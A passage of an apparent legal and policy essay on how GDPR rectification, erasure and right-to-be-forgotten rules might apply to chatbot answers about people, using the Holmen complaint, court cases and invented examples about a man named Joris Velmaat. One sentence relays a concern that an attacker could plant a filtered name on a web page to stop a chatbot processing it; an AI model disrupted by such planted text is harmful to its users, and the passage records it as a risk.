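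By then OpenAI had released a model that searched the web. noyb acknowledged that this might make the answer less likely to recur, though the original conversation was still available through its link. According to an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, ChatGPT stopped repeating the story, but noyb and Holmen feared that the model still held false information about him. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this, and a run of answers without the story proves only that the story is now rare.

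noyb named only OpenAI's American company as the respondent. It argued that the Norwegian authority could handle the case itself because OpenAI's Irish office mostly employed sales staff and took no real decisions about the model. But the Irish Data Protection Commission is now the lead authority. It also has noyb's 2024 complaint about a public figure's birth date, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. In late November 2026, twenty months after filing Holmen's complaint, noyb still listed it as pending, with no step recorded since 30 June 2025.

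The delay matters for the burden of proof. The CJEU could let search engines refuse doubtful requests because a regulator or court could then investigate them properly. The Irish authority received 16,160 new cases in 2025 and was on course to pass 20,000 in 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). If an operator wrongly refuses someone like Holmen, the error could easily last two years.

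Holmen's case would otherwise have been easy, even under the search rule, because he could quickly have shown that his sons are alive and that he is not in prison. More ordinary accusations are harder to disprove. A false claim that he had once hit a colleague would have been less shocking, but he might never have been able to refute it.

### What regulators have said about accuracy

The European Data Protection Board set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023 and published its report in May 2024. The taskforce accepted that a probabilistic system will sometimes make things up. It also noted that OpenAI processes personal data to train a model, not necessarily to provide accurate information. That purpose might have excused many inaccuracies, because the GDPR measures accuracy against the purpose for which a company uses the data.

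The taskforce found that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as accurate, including answers about individuals. Operators should therefore explain how a model produces text and warn that the text may be "biased or made up". Such warnings help prevent misunderstandings, but the taskforce called them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. It also observed that OpenAI steers people from rectification to erasure when it cannot correct an answer, according to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*.

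An operator therefore can't answer a complaint by pointing to the notice under the chat box. The report is less helpful on what the operator should do instead, because these findings give a reviewer no way to decide whether a disputed sentence is false. ThePrint reported that the taskforce offered its findings only as a "common denominator" among national authorities whose investigations were still open.

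The Italian authority came closest to a decision. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) records OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT had warned users about errors since its launch, and that no language model can be fully accurate. OpenAI also argued that it was working on accuracy to make ChatGPT more useful, not because anyone should rely on it as an accurate source. The authority found the legal question far from resolved. It classed the alleged inaccuracy as a continuing breach that was still going on when OpenAI's Irish company took over European users in February 2024. The authority could therefore no longer decide the issue, and it sent the file to Ireland.

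The Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million for other breaches, such as lacking a proper legal basis for training. A Rome court annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, holding that the authority had lost its power to act once OpenAI had an Irish establishment. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, disputes that conclusion. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final decision by any European authority about ChatGPT's launch period.

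The accuracy question is now with the Irish authority, which has given little sign of how it will answer. In September it published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on five years of supervising AI products. The chapter on data protection in AI technologies has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy. This may mean very little, because the report covers the authority's advice to companies before they launch products, not its handling of complaints. But operators still have no official test to follow.

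### Whether a fabrication is personal data at all

All the GDPR arguments assume that a false sentence about a person is that person's data. Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026), privacy specialists at a law firm and at Volkswagen respectively, question this in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. They point out that a model that hallucinates creates new content rather than reproducing a wrong record from its training text. They argue that a lawyer should ask whether this content is personal data before asking whether it breaches the accuracy principle, and that the answer to the first question depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual.

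There is a good argument that a false statement about a person can still be personal data. If false statements didn't count, the GDPR's right to rectification would have nothing to correct.

On the other hand, a user can ask a model for a thriller and happen to get a murderer called Joris Velmaat. It would be strange if the plumber of that name could then demand an accurate account of himself, because the accuracy principle makes no sense for a fictional character, even one who shares a real person's name. Distinguishing fact from fiction excludes this case while keeping most false statements subject to the law.

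The answer Holmen received was clearly presented as fact. He asked who a named person was, and the reply read like a news summary. Meyerdierks and Jansen themselves note that the full name and the details resembling his life identified him. Cases are harder when someone shares an answer outside the conversation that produced it. If a tenant asks for a scandalous story about "my landlord, Joris Velmaat" and forwards only the result, the recipient won't know that the tenant asked for fiction. The operator should probably judge the statement by the conversation, because that is all it could have known about, and treat the forwarding as the tenant's responsibility.

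If users take a model's answers as fact despite a warning at the bottom of the screen that they may contain errors, the answers appear factual. The taskforce's findings therefore count heavily against any argument by operators that a general warning makes every answer a kind of fiction.

A requester who lost this argument could still turn to the law of reputation, which the German courts in Munich and Aachen relied on. It protects people from false statements whether or not these count as personal data. But a lawsuit costs money, unlike a complaint to a data protection authority, so a private individual who could not use the GDPR could in practice be left without a remedy they can afford.

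### Show a source or withdraw the claim

No authority has set a test, so operators have to choose one. They could copy the search rule and keep a statement until the requester proves it false. Or they could treat a denial as a reason to look for a source, and withdraw the statement if they find none. The second option is very different from accepting every denial, which the Advocate General rightly opposed, because somebody still has to look for a source before the operator decides.

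"Source" here has to mean a document that supports the claim today, even if the model did not learn the claim from it. The operator usually cannot trace the text from which the model learned a claim.

How strongly an empty search suggests that a claim is false depends on the claim. Suppose a reviewer would find a page about a real event of a certain kind with probability *p*, and would never find one about a fabricated event. An empty search then multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 1/(1 − *p*). A father's conviction for murdering two sons would be national news, so *p* might be 0.99, and an empty search would raise the odds a hundredfold. For a plumber's loss of his licence, *p* might be 0.3, and an empty search would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.4. A reviewer who started with even odds would end up 99% sure that the first claim was false, but only 59% sure about the second.

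For most ordinary accusations, a search that finds no supporting evidence still leaves real doubt about whether the claim is false, and the rule determines who bears that doubt. There is a strong case for placing it on the operator, which produced the claim and can search for evidence more easily than the requester can prove that something didn't happen.

The main argument against the rule is that people will deny true statements about themselves. Some requesters have lied to search engines, and one sent Google a forged acquittal. A bare denial is much easier to produce than a forgery, so a rule that rewards denials will attract more of them. Some true claims will also lack a source, perhaps because a newspaper has closed its archive or put it behind a paywall. In those cases, a landlord who cheated his tenants would be able to get himself removed from the model's answers by emailing a false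 denial.

The figures below are invented to illustrate how much depends on the honesty of the people who complain. The assumptions are that 40% of people with a false claim against them can document that it is false, and that reviewers find a source for 90% of true claims and wrongly accept one for 5% of false claims.

| Per 1,000 complaints | Requester must prove falsity | Operator must show a source |
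|---|---|---|
| *700 of the disputed claims are false* | | |
| False claims left in place | 420 | 35 |
| True claims withdrawn | 0 | 30 |
| *100 of the disputed claims are false* | | |
| False claims left in place | 60 | 5 |
| True claims withdrawn | 0 | 90 |

Which rule is better depends partly on how many complaints are honest, and nobody has published that proportion. If most are honest, making the operator show a source removes 385 more false claims but loses 30 true ones. The search rule would then be better only if losing a true claim did about 13 times as much harm as leaving a false one. If nine complaints in ten are dishonest, the same change removes 55 more false claims but loses 90 true ones, which is hard to justify unless the false claims are considerably more harmful.

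Wrongly withdrawing a true claim is also easier to correct than wrongly keeping a false one. Anyone who finds a source for a withdrawn claim can send it to the operator, who can then restore the claim. When the operator keeps a false claim, the requester has already sent all the evidence they have. This favours withdrawal even when a fair number of requesters are lying.

Cost is a weaker objection. Erdos doubts that investigating would overburden even a search engine, given Google's resources, and an AI operator can use software for the first search. A small company that rents another company's model has less money and no access to the training text, but it can still look things up on the web.

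This rule could also remove correct answers, since Oumi found that many AI Overviews were correct but poorly sourced. But it would apply only after a complaint, and a reviewer could look beyond the linked pages. It should also cover only damaging factual claims about private individuals. A false denial by a minister or the head of a large company would harm the public more, and there is usually plenty of material to check claims about them.

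### One procedure and three requests

A reviewer could combine the two rules, using the source rule for claims that nobody else has published and the search rule for claims that somebody has. The procedure would have four steps:

1. Check that the answer presents the claim as fact, and that readers would take it to be about the requester.
2. Withhold the claim during the review, unless the answer already links to a page that supports it and clearly describes the requester.
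3. Look for a source, first in any pages that the service retrieved, then in news archives and public registers. The source must contain the claim itself and enough detail to show whom it describes.
4. If there is no source, withdraw the claim. If the source describes someone else, stop attaching the claim to the requester. If it describes the requester, treat the request like one about a link, and keep the claim unless the requester's evidence makes the error obvious.

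The second step has an exception because otherwise a person with a well-documented conviction could hide it for a month at a time by sending one denial after another.

Velmaat first complains about the statement that he lost his gas fitter's licence after an explosion in 2019. The answer gives his name, trade and town, so it is about him. The reviewer withholds the claim, searches for the explosion, the licence and the name, and finds nothing. Velmaat might have lost under the search rule, because an empty search does not make the falsehood obvious, but under this procedure he wins without sending any proof. If he can easily get a letter from the licensing body, it would still be worth asking for, since a positive record would settle what the empty search leaves open.

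His other complaint is about the statement that he went to prison for fraud. This time the search finds a newspaper report about a Joris Velmaat who was sentenced to prison for fraud. The report describes a 58-year-old car dealer from Antwerp, but the requester is a plumber from Ghent. These details are enough to show that the statement confuses two people, so the requester does not have to send a criminal record certificate. A hurried reviewer might miss them and refuse the request. The claim can stay in answers about the car dealer. If the report had given only a name, or if a father and son with the same name ran the same firm, the reviewer would have to ask for more identifying information, such as a date of birth. If nobody can tie a report to the requester, the reviewer should not count it as a source.

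The car dealer then writes in to say that he has no convictions and that the model has confused him with a plumber in Ghent. The denial is clever because the operator has just corrected the reverse mistake. The reviewer finds the same newspaper report, and it matches the details the dealer gave on the form. The burden of proof now moves to him, as it would in search, because a newspaper has published the claim and he can be expected to have documents about his own trial. His denial does not make the report obviously wrong, so the operator keeps the claim.

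The requester might send a judgment showing that an appeal court acquitted him. The reviewer should confirm it with the court, and if it is genuine, the statement as written is manifestly inaccurate. If the court has no record of it, the refusal stands. But if the newspaper had taken down its report and no other source survived, his false claim would have succeeded. An operator that adopts this rule should expect that to happen occasionally.

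The car dealer could also admit the conviction and ask the operator to leave it out because it is old and he has served his sentence.

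## Weighing privacy against public interest when the statement is true

If the Antwerp car dealer admits his fraud conviction, the reviewer has no facts left to check. The dealer wants the model to leave out a true statement that a newspaper published lawfully. Costeja González was in much the same position in 2014. Search operators decide such requests with a balancing test, and its results are hardest to predict for crime, where Google's reviewers delisted just under half of the pages people complained about.

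### What goes into the balance

According to Bertram and colleagues, Google's reviewers consider a request's validity, the requester's identity, the content of the page and its source. The validity check is mostly about form. A request must give exact URLs and come from someone connected to a European country where the right applies. Reviewers then consider whether the requester is genuine, and whether they are a child, a politician, a professional or a public figure. For content, they ask how private the information is, whether the requester agreed to its publication, and who might need it. Customers may need to know about a business, for instance, and the general public about a violent crime. Reviewers also consider what kind of site the page is on. A government page, unlike a forum post, may exist because the state decided that people should know something.

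The regulators' list is longer. The Article 29 Working Party, in which national data protection authorities met before the European Data Protection Board replaced it, adopted thirteen criteria in November 2014. The English judge Warby (2018), in *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC*, applied all thirteen to two men's old convictions. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) kept them in use under the GDPR, and Google describes its own criteria as aligned with them. They overlap a good deal, and most fit under five headings:

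| Factor | Reasons to keep the link | Reasons to delist it |
|---|---|---|
| Role in public life | The person holds office, runs a business or belongs to a regulated profession | The person has no public role, or is a child |
| Nature of the information | It concerns working life or a serious offence | It concerns health, sexuality, religion or home life, or a minor offence |
| Age | It is recent, or still bears on what the person does | It is out of date, or the person has moved on |
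| Harm | The person can point to no particular harm | It costs the person jobs, damages private life or puts them in danger |
| Source | A journalist reported it, the law required its publication, or the person made it public | The person never agreed to publication, or has withdrawn consent |

The Working Party's idea of a role in public life is broader than fame. Its rule of thumb was to ask whether finding the information through a name search would protect people against "improper public or professional conduct". By that standard, a plumber has a small public role, but only for pages about his plumbing and not for pages about his divorce.

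The criteria have no numerical weights, but the person's rights prevail as a rule. Since 2018, when someone objects to a link, the operator has had to show compelling grounds for keeping it. According to the European Data Protection Board, an operator that cannot show such grounds must delist the link without going through the other criteria.

### How courts have applied the criteria

In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU set a stricter standard for sensitive information. Four people in France had asked Google to delist pages about them. Google refused, and the French authority, the CNIL, rejected their complaints. One was a former election candidate who objected to a satirical montage alleging an affair with the mayor she had worked for. Another was a former Church of Scientology spokesman named in an article about a member's suicide. The third was investigated over party funding, starting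 in 1995, until a judge discharged him in 2010, and most of the articles about him predated the discharge. The fourth had been sentenced to seven years in prison for sexually assaulting children.

The CJEU left the French court to decide the four cases and explained how to decide them. If a page contains data about matters such as health, sex life, religion or criminal proceedings, the operator must in principle delist the link. It can refuse if the link is "strictly necessary" for the freedom of information of people who might search for the name. For reports of an earlier stage of criminal proceedings, the Court listed the factors to consider: how serious the offence was, how the case ended, how much time has passed, the person's public role and past conduct, the public's interest at the time of the request, the form of the publication and its consequences for the person.

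Reviewers will struggle to tell "strictly necessary" from "necessary", and "strictly" probably matters only in close cases. The Court also held that even an operator that rightly keeps its links must arrange the results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position. For the man in the party funding case, a page reporting his discharge would have to come first.

The English High Court decided the cases of two businessmen, known only as NT1 and NT2, in April 2018, when it still applied EU law. Both had "spent" convictions, which English law treats as over. Google had refused to delist most of the links about them. The table draws on Mr Justice Warby's judgment and the High Court's summary of *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018).

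| | NT1 | NT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Conspiracy to account falsely, in a property business that dealt with the public | Conspiracy to carry out surveillance, mainly to identify people who had threatened and attacked his company |
| Sentence | Four years | Six months |
| Plea | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Without a change in the law in March 2014 | The conviction would never have become spent | It would have become spent that July |
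| Attitude at trial against Google | Disputed the criminal court's findings | Expressed remorse, which the judge believed |
| Later career | Still in business, handling large sums | In a different field |
| Children | Adult | Some still at school |
| Result | Links stayed | Links delisted |

Warby thought the criterion about criminal offences was the most important for both men. He held that a person's right to private life generally comes into play when their conviction becomes spent. From then on, the fact that it is spent is normally a weighty reason against disclosure, though other reasons can outweigh it.

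The judge gave less weight to damage to reputation. The same Act that lets convictions become spent also prevents offenders from suing for defamation over a true report of one, unless the publisher acted with malice. He thought it would be odd to let them avoid that policy through data protection law. This weakened NT1's case because most of his complaints concerned his standing in business. The threats he described, and the one failed deal he could detail, also dated from before his conviction became spent.

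NT1's behaviour since prison further weakened his case. He had published blog and social media posts praising his own integrity, so the old reports corrected the record. The judge also found some of his evidence dishonest and did not trust him to be truthful with future business contacts.

The two men differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference would have been enough. A reviewer working from a web form also couldn't have seen some of them, because Warby judged remorse and honesty by watching each man answer questions in court. An operator that gave credit for remorse on a form would mostly reward well-written apologies, which a chatbot can now write in seconds. It would do better to rely on things it can check, such as the criminal sentence, the date and the person's current occupation.

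NT2 won the removal of links from searches on his name, but the articles stayed online. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights considered a more drastic remedy in *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023). In 1994 the newspaper *Le Soir* had named a driver who caused a fatal accident. A court later convicted him, and he obtained legal rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008 the newspaper put its archive online, where a search for his name would find the article. The Belgian courts ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the name with an "X" in the online version.

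By twelve votes to five, the Grand Chamber rejected Hurbain's argument that the order violated his freedom of expression. It weighed much the same factors as the data protection regulators, along with how easily people could reach the archive and how the order would affect press freedom. The driver was a private individual, the events were old and no longer of topical interest, and the original article remained unchanged in the paper archive. The majority said that newspapers do not have to search their archives for such cases unless someone asks.

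*Hurbain* concerned a newspaper, the kind of publisher with the strongest claim to keep its text unchanged, so the five dissents are not surprising. The case matters for AI models because it separates the person from the event, leaving the public with a full account of the accident except for the driver's name.

### Which factor decided in Google's examples

Google has published short, anonymous accounts of some of its decisions. In one account from Bertram and colleagues, a former performer on an adult webcam site asked Google to delist nude images from that time. Google agreed because the images were sensitive and the requester now had a career outside the adult industry. Google refused a prominent former politician's request to delist a Wikipedia page describing a conviction he claimed was spent. He too had left his old job, but a politician's public role continues after he leaves office.

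Two other requests concerned government pages. One person asked Google to delist three links to a Spanish notice summoning them to the city hall over a tax debt, and Google delisted all three. Another, who had gone to prison for managing companies while under a bankruptcy order, asked it to delist a 2015 government page describing the case. Google refused, citing the official source and the page's relevance to the requester's profession. The official source can't have been enough by itself, since Google delisted the Spanish notice, which was also official. The European Data Protection Board similarly holds that a legal duty to publish something suggests a public interest in it, but does not determine whether a search on the person's name should find it.

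Age can also count for less than people expect, because a political event can become part of history over the years in which a tax debt becomes irrelevant. Google describes a request from Belgium to delist two news articles from 2007 and two archived documents from the 1980s. The requester had taken part in the events they covered, which were important historical events in a South American country. The requester said the pages endangered the family's physical and psychological stability. Google kept all four links because of the historical nature of the events.

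### The objection that reviewers differ and give few reasons

These accounts are tidy because Google wrote them afterwards and chose which to publish. When Google refuses a request, it emails the requester what it calls "a brief explanation". Even the published reasons can be hard to follow. A social worker asked Google to delist five articles on behalf of someone sentenced in 2006 to seven years for raping and abusing a relative and two other minors. Google kept four of them because of the severity of the crime, the sentence and "the time that had passed since the sentence had ended". It doesn't say how much time had passed or how much would have been enough, and it isn't clear from the wording whether the time counted against the request.

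The test is so open that two careful reviewers could easily reach opposite results on the same page. Google refused NT2's first request within nine days, and a judge later overruled it but found that the company had taken reasonable care. Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have published a study in which two reviewers decide the same requests separately.

DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for technology companies, told regulators that data protection authorities confirm search engines' decisions in most of the appeals they review, and that appeals are a small fraction of all requests. It took this as a sign that the criteria work well. This is somewhat reassuring, but DIGITALEUROPE is an interested party and gave no figures. Also, when an authority confirms a refusal to delist, it may be finding only that the refusal was reasonable, and granting the request might have been reasonable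 too.

A better reply to the charge of inconsistency is that reviewers disagree mainly about borderline cases. They delist nearly every home address and almost no criticism of politicians, but a twelve-year-old conviction will be harder to judge under any criteria. This partly answers the charge, but it doesn't address the lack of reasons given for decisions. Google can fairly withhold its reasons from the public to protect the requester's privacy, but that doesn't justify withholding them from the requester, who already knows the facts. An AI operator could easily tell each requester which of the five factors counted for and against them.

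It could also have two people decide a sample of requests without seeing each other's answers. Two reviewers who each granted 48% of crime requests at random would agree about half the time (0.48² + 0.52² ≈ 0.50), so an agreement rate of 70% would be only about 20 percentage points better than chance.

### What carries over to a model

Two factors from search delisting, the person's role in public life and the sensitivity of the information, apply unchanged to AI outputs. A person's public role is the same whether a user reads about it in a link or in an answer, and a diagnosis is at least as private in a chatbot's answer as in a list of search results. The CJEU has not decided whether its "strictly necessary" standard for sensitive information also applies to generated statements.

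The age of the information matters for model outputs too, but it can be harder to see. A search result usually shows a headline and often a date, so the reader can tell that the article is old, whereas a model may output "He was convicted of fraud" with no date. A model that answers from its weights may also have finished training before the conviction became spent. An operator that decides to keep an old fact should at least make sure that the answer includes the year.

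Harm may even be easier to measure for AI outputs than for search results. Warby had no evidence of how many people had searched for NT1's name. An AI operator that keeps its users' conversations could count the questions about a person and the answers that mentioned that person's conviction.

The source of the information is a much weaker guide for judging a model's answer. Search reviewers decide on each URL, so they can keep a link to an official notice and delist a forum post about the same person. A model may combine both with a newspaper's court report and describe someone as a convicted fraudster whose company failed and whom former customers still warn against. The reader can't tell which page supports which part, so the forum post's claim may seem to have the authority of the official notice. A reviewer would have to split the answer into claims and find the best page behind each.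 If a claim comes from the model's weights alone, the reviewer can still look for a published source, but can't assume that the model drew on it.

Operators might argue that the law's protection for journalism also covers them, since their models now write prose. Google made a similar argument against NT1, on the ground that it helps people find newspaper articles. Warby rejected this because not all communication is journalism, and Google lists journalists' work only incidentally, while pursuing its own commercial purpose. He also noted that there was no evidence that anyone at Google had considered the public interest in the links before NT1 complained. An AI operator does more of the writing than a search engine does, but nobody there considers the public interest before an answer appears either, so the argument would probably fail again.

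#### Profiles, and what comes first

The CJEU's original concern about name searches was that a user could assemble a profile of someone from the results. A model assembles the profile itself. One page might give the street where a woman lives, another might mention her divorce, and a third might show which school her children attend. A reviewer who judged each page separately might leave at least two of them in the search results, but a stranger could learn where to wait for her from an answer that combines all three. The reviewer therefore has to judge the whole answer as well as each claim in it.

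A model also selects which facts to mention and which to put first. A results page has room for ten links, and the user decides which to open, while an answer to "Who is X?" may be three sentences long. If the most detailed text on the web about a private individual is a court report, the conviction could easily take up two of those sentences. The duty in *GC and Others* to make the overall picture reflect the current legal position would suit models well. Under it, an answer could not describe an arrest and leave the acquittal for a follow-up question.

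A model's answer can be fairer than a list of links in one respect, because it can include, alongside the conviction, the facts that it is twelve years old, that the sentence is over and that the person has changed jobs. This context reduces the harm of answering and slightly strengthens the case for doing so.

#### A new form for the name-search limit

Delisting is a tolerable compromise largely because it applies only to searches for the person's name. Historians and journalists who search for the event can still find the article, so a wrong decision to delist does limited damage.

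In a conversation, an answer can be about a particular person even when the question doesn't name him. A user may ask who Joris Velmaat of Antwerp is, and then "Has he ever been in trouble with the law?" A user could also describe him as the old man at a certain garden centre who used to sell cars. A question about a trial may also produce a name that the user never typed.

The closest equivalent to the search rule is to distinguish questions that start from a person from those that start from an event. The operator should treat a question like a search on a name if, read with the rest of the conversation, it picks out a person and the answer would reveal something about them that the user had not already learned there. If the user started from an event, the operator should let the model describe the event. Some questions will fall in between. A request for a list of everyone convicted of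 fraud in Antwerp in a given year names nobody but would yield dozens of names, so it is safer to treat it as a question about people.

### A twelve-year-old conviction

Suppose the newspaper report about the Antwerp dealer is twelve years old. A court had sentenced him to eighteen months in prison for turning back the odometers of used cars. The conviction is now spent. He is 70, no longer sells cars, and works part-time in a garden centre. He asks the operator to keep the conviction out of its model's answers.

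Like NT1, he committed a dishonest offence in the course of business, but his sentence was much shorter and, like NT2, he has since left the trade in which he offended. He holds no public office, is probably unknown outside Antwerp, and now deals with garden centre customers, who are not at risk of odometer fraud. The report came from a newspaper, which counts against him, but only moderately. A search reviewer should probably delist the link for searches on his name, though another could reasonably refuse.

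#### "Who is Joris Velmaat?"

The best argument for mentioning the conviction is that it may be the only notable thing on record about him. Someone about to lend him money might ask this question, and an answer that mentioned only the garden centre would falsely reassure them. Unlike a search user, they would have no list of other results to look through.

However, the question is very general, and nothing in it suggests that the person asking is interested in his past or needs to know about it. Most people who ask it will be neighbours, new colleagues or merely curious, and an answer that began with the fraud would make it the main thing they knew about him.

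The operator should leave the man's conviction out of the model's answer. The lender has a real interest in knowing about it, but can ask him for references or look for his name in a court archive. The model should give whatever harmless public information it has, or reply that it has little reliable information about him. It should not add that there is something it cannot discuss.

#### "Does Joris Velmaat have a criminal record?"

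This case is harder because the user has asked for the very fact at issue. A charity choosing a treasurer has a good reason to ask, and the true answer is in a newspaper. Declining to answer would protect a man who cheated his customers and disadvantage people who are trying to be careful. The model also must not reply "no", because that would be a lie.

The case for declining is that rehabilitation laws exist to deal with this question. As Warby noted, Parliament made exceptions that still allow people to learn of spent convictions. Those exceptions depend on who is asking and why, and a model cannot check either. For example, a user can falsely claim to run a charity. A twelve-year-old newspaper report is also a poor substitute for a criminal record, because an appeal court may since have overturned the conviction.

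The operator should have the model decline here too, and explain how an employer or charity can lawfully request an official check. The reply must be the same for every private individual, including the plumber in Ghent, who has no convictions. If the model declined only when there was a conviction to withhold, a refusal would reveal that the person had one. Suppose that 2% of private individuals have a conviction that the operator has agreed to withhold, and that the model declines for all of them and, for unrelated reasons, for 3% of everyone else. A user who got a refusal could then infer a 40% chance that the person had such a conviction (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03)). If the model declines for everyone, the chance stays at 2%.

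The drawback is that the model also withholds recent and serious convictions of private individuals when someone asks in this form. An operator could make an exception for serious offences that are not spent. Users would soon learn that a refusal then means the person has no serious and recent conviction, but this reveals much less than a refusal that means the person has a conviction of some kind.

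The decision should change if the man's circumstances do. If he went back to selling cars, his customers would have a strong interest in knowing how he treated earlier ones. The same would be true if he took charge of other people's savings, or advertised that he had always traded honestly, as NT1 more or less did. The operator would then have reason to reopen the case and let the model mention the conviction, with its date.

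#### "What happened in the Antwerp odometer trial?"

The user has not named anyone and may be a student, a journalist or someone who doubts the mileage on a car they bought. The case for a full answer, including the name, is strong. Criminal trials are public, and the CJEU, following the Strasbourg court, has acknowledged that people have an interest in researching past events as well as following current ones. After a successful delisting request, a search for the trial would still lead to the article, which gives the name.

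The strongest argument for declining to name the man is that once the model names him, the user can ask where he lives and works now. Within a minute, the model has connected a forgotten trial to a pensioner's current life. With a search engine, users have to make that connection themselves, and most would not bother.

For that reason, the model should withhold the name but still describe the fraud, the verdict and the sentence. It should refer to "a car dealer" and link to the newspaper report. This is close to what the Belgian courts ordered in *Hurbain*, except that the newspaper's own text stays unchanged and anyone who wants the name can open the link.

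Hiding a name that is one click away can still be useful. Delisting has always worked by making information harder to find, and small obstacles stop a lot of people. Warby said that "Accessibility is not the same thing as actual access" in response to Google's argument that the reports about NT1 would remain online anyway.

If the user opens the report, comes back with the name and asks what the man is doing now, the question is now about a person. The model should not pretend the trial never happened, because the user has just read about it, but it should not help the user find the garden centre.

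## Choosing a remedy when there is no link to remove

Delisting is a mild remedy. It removes one page from the search results for one name and leaves the page itself online. An employee can check in seconds that the link has gone, and can restore it if the decision was wrong, as Google did after discovering the forged acquittal. Google could accept the risk of delisting three million URLs partly because each mistake did little damage.

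An AI operator that grants a request has more remedies to choose from than a search engine does, but most of them affect more than the disputed statement or are harder to check and undo than removing a link.

### Dropping a page from retrieval

If an answer draws on a web page, the operator can stop its software from fetching that page for questions about the person. This is the closest equivalent to delisting. The page stays online, the model is unchanged, and the operator can reverse the decision by deleting one entry from a list. This remedy would suit the Antwerp car dealer if the service gets his old conviction from the newspaper report. The service should still be able to use the report to answer questions about the odometer trial, provided it leaves out his name.

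The block has to cover the search queries the software writes as well as the user's own words. For example, a user may ask about "the old man at the garden centre", and the software may turn that into a search for Joris Velmaat.

The conviction can still come back, because another page may carry the same story or the model may produce it from its weights. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) describes a test that separates these causes in models that look up facts in an external database. The tester asks the model for a fact while the fact is in the database, again after deleting it with retrieval still on, and finally with retrieval off. A correct answer with retrieval off suggests that the weights hold the fact. A correct answer only with retrieval on probably came from another entry. An operator could run the same test with web pages, and would then know whether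 to look for a copy of the report or choose a different remedy.

Dropping a page helps less when the model has conflated two people. Suppose it attributes an accurate fraud report about a dealer named Joris Velmaat to a plumber with the same name. If the operator drops the report for every question about "Joris Velmaat", that resolves the plumber's complaint, but it also removes the report from answers about the dealer, whose own request may have been refused. When the model has fabricated a claim, there is usually no page to drop.

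### Blocking a name

An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it and leaves the weights unchanged. The simplest kind looks for a name and stops the answer if it finds one.

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not produce the name "David Mayer". When they asked who he was, it broke off, removed the text on the screen and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the name ended the chat wherever it appeared in a prompt. Willison (2024) lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

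OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It then said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and fixed the problem for David Mayer. The environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, the best-known person the name might refer to, told The Guardian that he had not asked for his name to be removed, as ZME Science reported. After the fix, ChatGPT users got a reply that the name could refer to several people and a question about which one they meant, but the other five names still produced an error, according to Entrepreneur.

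OpenAI did not explain why it had blocked those five. In a comment under Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, Benj Edwards, who covered the story for Ars Technica, traced the filter to April 2023. He linked it to a settlement with Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of bribery. A settlement is hard to reconcile with reports that Hood dropped the matter over legal costs, but the date fits his complaint. Techdirt's own article suggests that Scorza, a board member of the Italian data protection authority, had sent a deletion request and that OpenAI responded by blocking his name.

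A name filter is inexpensive, quick to install and easy to reverse. It also blocks a false claim however it is worded, as long as the name appears. But Hood was an elected mayor, and the filter stopped people from asking ChatGPT about his work or the bribery he had exposed. The error message also revealed the filter, so anyone who saw it could guess that the person had complained, and might wonder about what. Entrepreneur relayed a further concern from Ars Technica that blocked names give attackers a new way to interfere with the chatbot, for example by putting one on a web page to stop ChatGPT from processing the page.

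#### What namesakes lose

Suppose 400 people are called Jan Peeters, and users ask a chatbot about each of them 40 times a year. One Jan Peeters complains about a false fraud claim that appears in 2% of the answers about him. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic would be similar for any common name.

The false claim appears in 0.8 answers a year on average (40 × 0.02). To stop it, a name filter would block all 16,000 answers about anyone called Jan Peeters, or 20,000 answers for every false one it prevents. If all the namesakes attract the same number of questions, this ratio is the number of people who share the name divided by the error rate (400/0.02).

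With only two people called Joris Velmaat, the ratio falls to 100. Even then, half of the blocked answers would be about the other man, and nearly all the rest would be harmless answers about the plumber, including those that might have brought him customers. If one namesake is a politician or singer whom thousands of people ask about, the block would stop many more harmless answers than the number of namesakes suggests.

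A name filter is therefore defensible only as an emergency measure, for a few days, when the claim is very damaging and the operator has nothing more precise ready.

#### The complaint about a birth date

OpenAI initially said it had no more precise remedy. On 29 April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT had repeatedly given him a wrong date of birth. When he asked OpenAI to correct or erase it, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data, and that it could block information on certain prompts, such as those with his name, only by blocking everything about him.

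noyb concluded that a system which cannot produce accurate results should not generate data about individuals. That would rule out nearly every answer about a person, since no model is always right. But OpenAI's reply was also too pessimistic about what a filter can do. A birth date is one of the easiest facts to recognise in a text, because it is a date and usually stands close to a word like "born". A filter could have removed any birth date given for Schrems and left the rest of the answer alone, even if OpenAI did not know the right one.

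OpenAI's present procedure seems to go further than its reply did. OpenAI now advises requesters to specify whether the problem is a name, an email address, a phone number or a particular URL, so that its staff can find it quickly. It does not describe what staff do next. It promises to prevent the data from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, but makes no promise about the model's weights.

### Blocking one claim about one person

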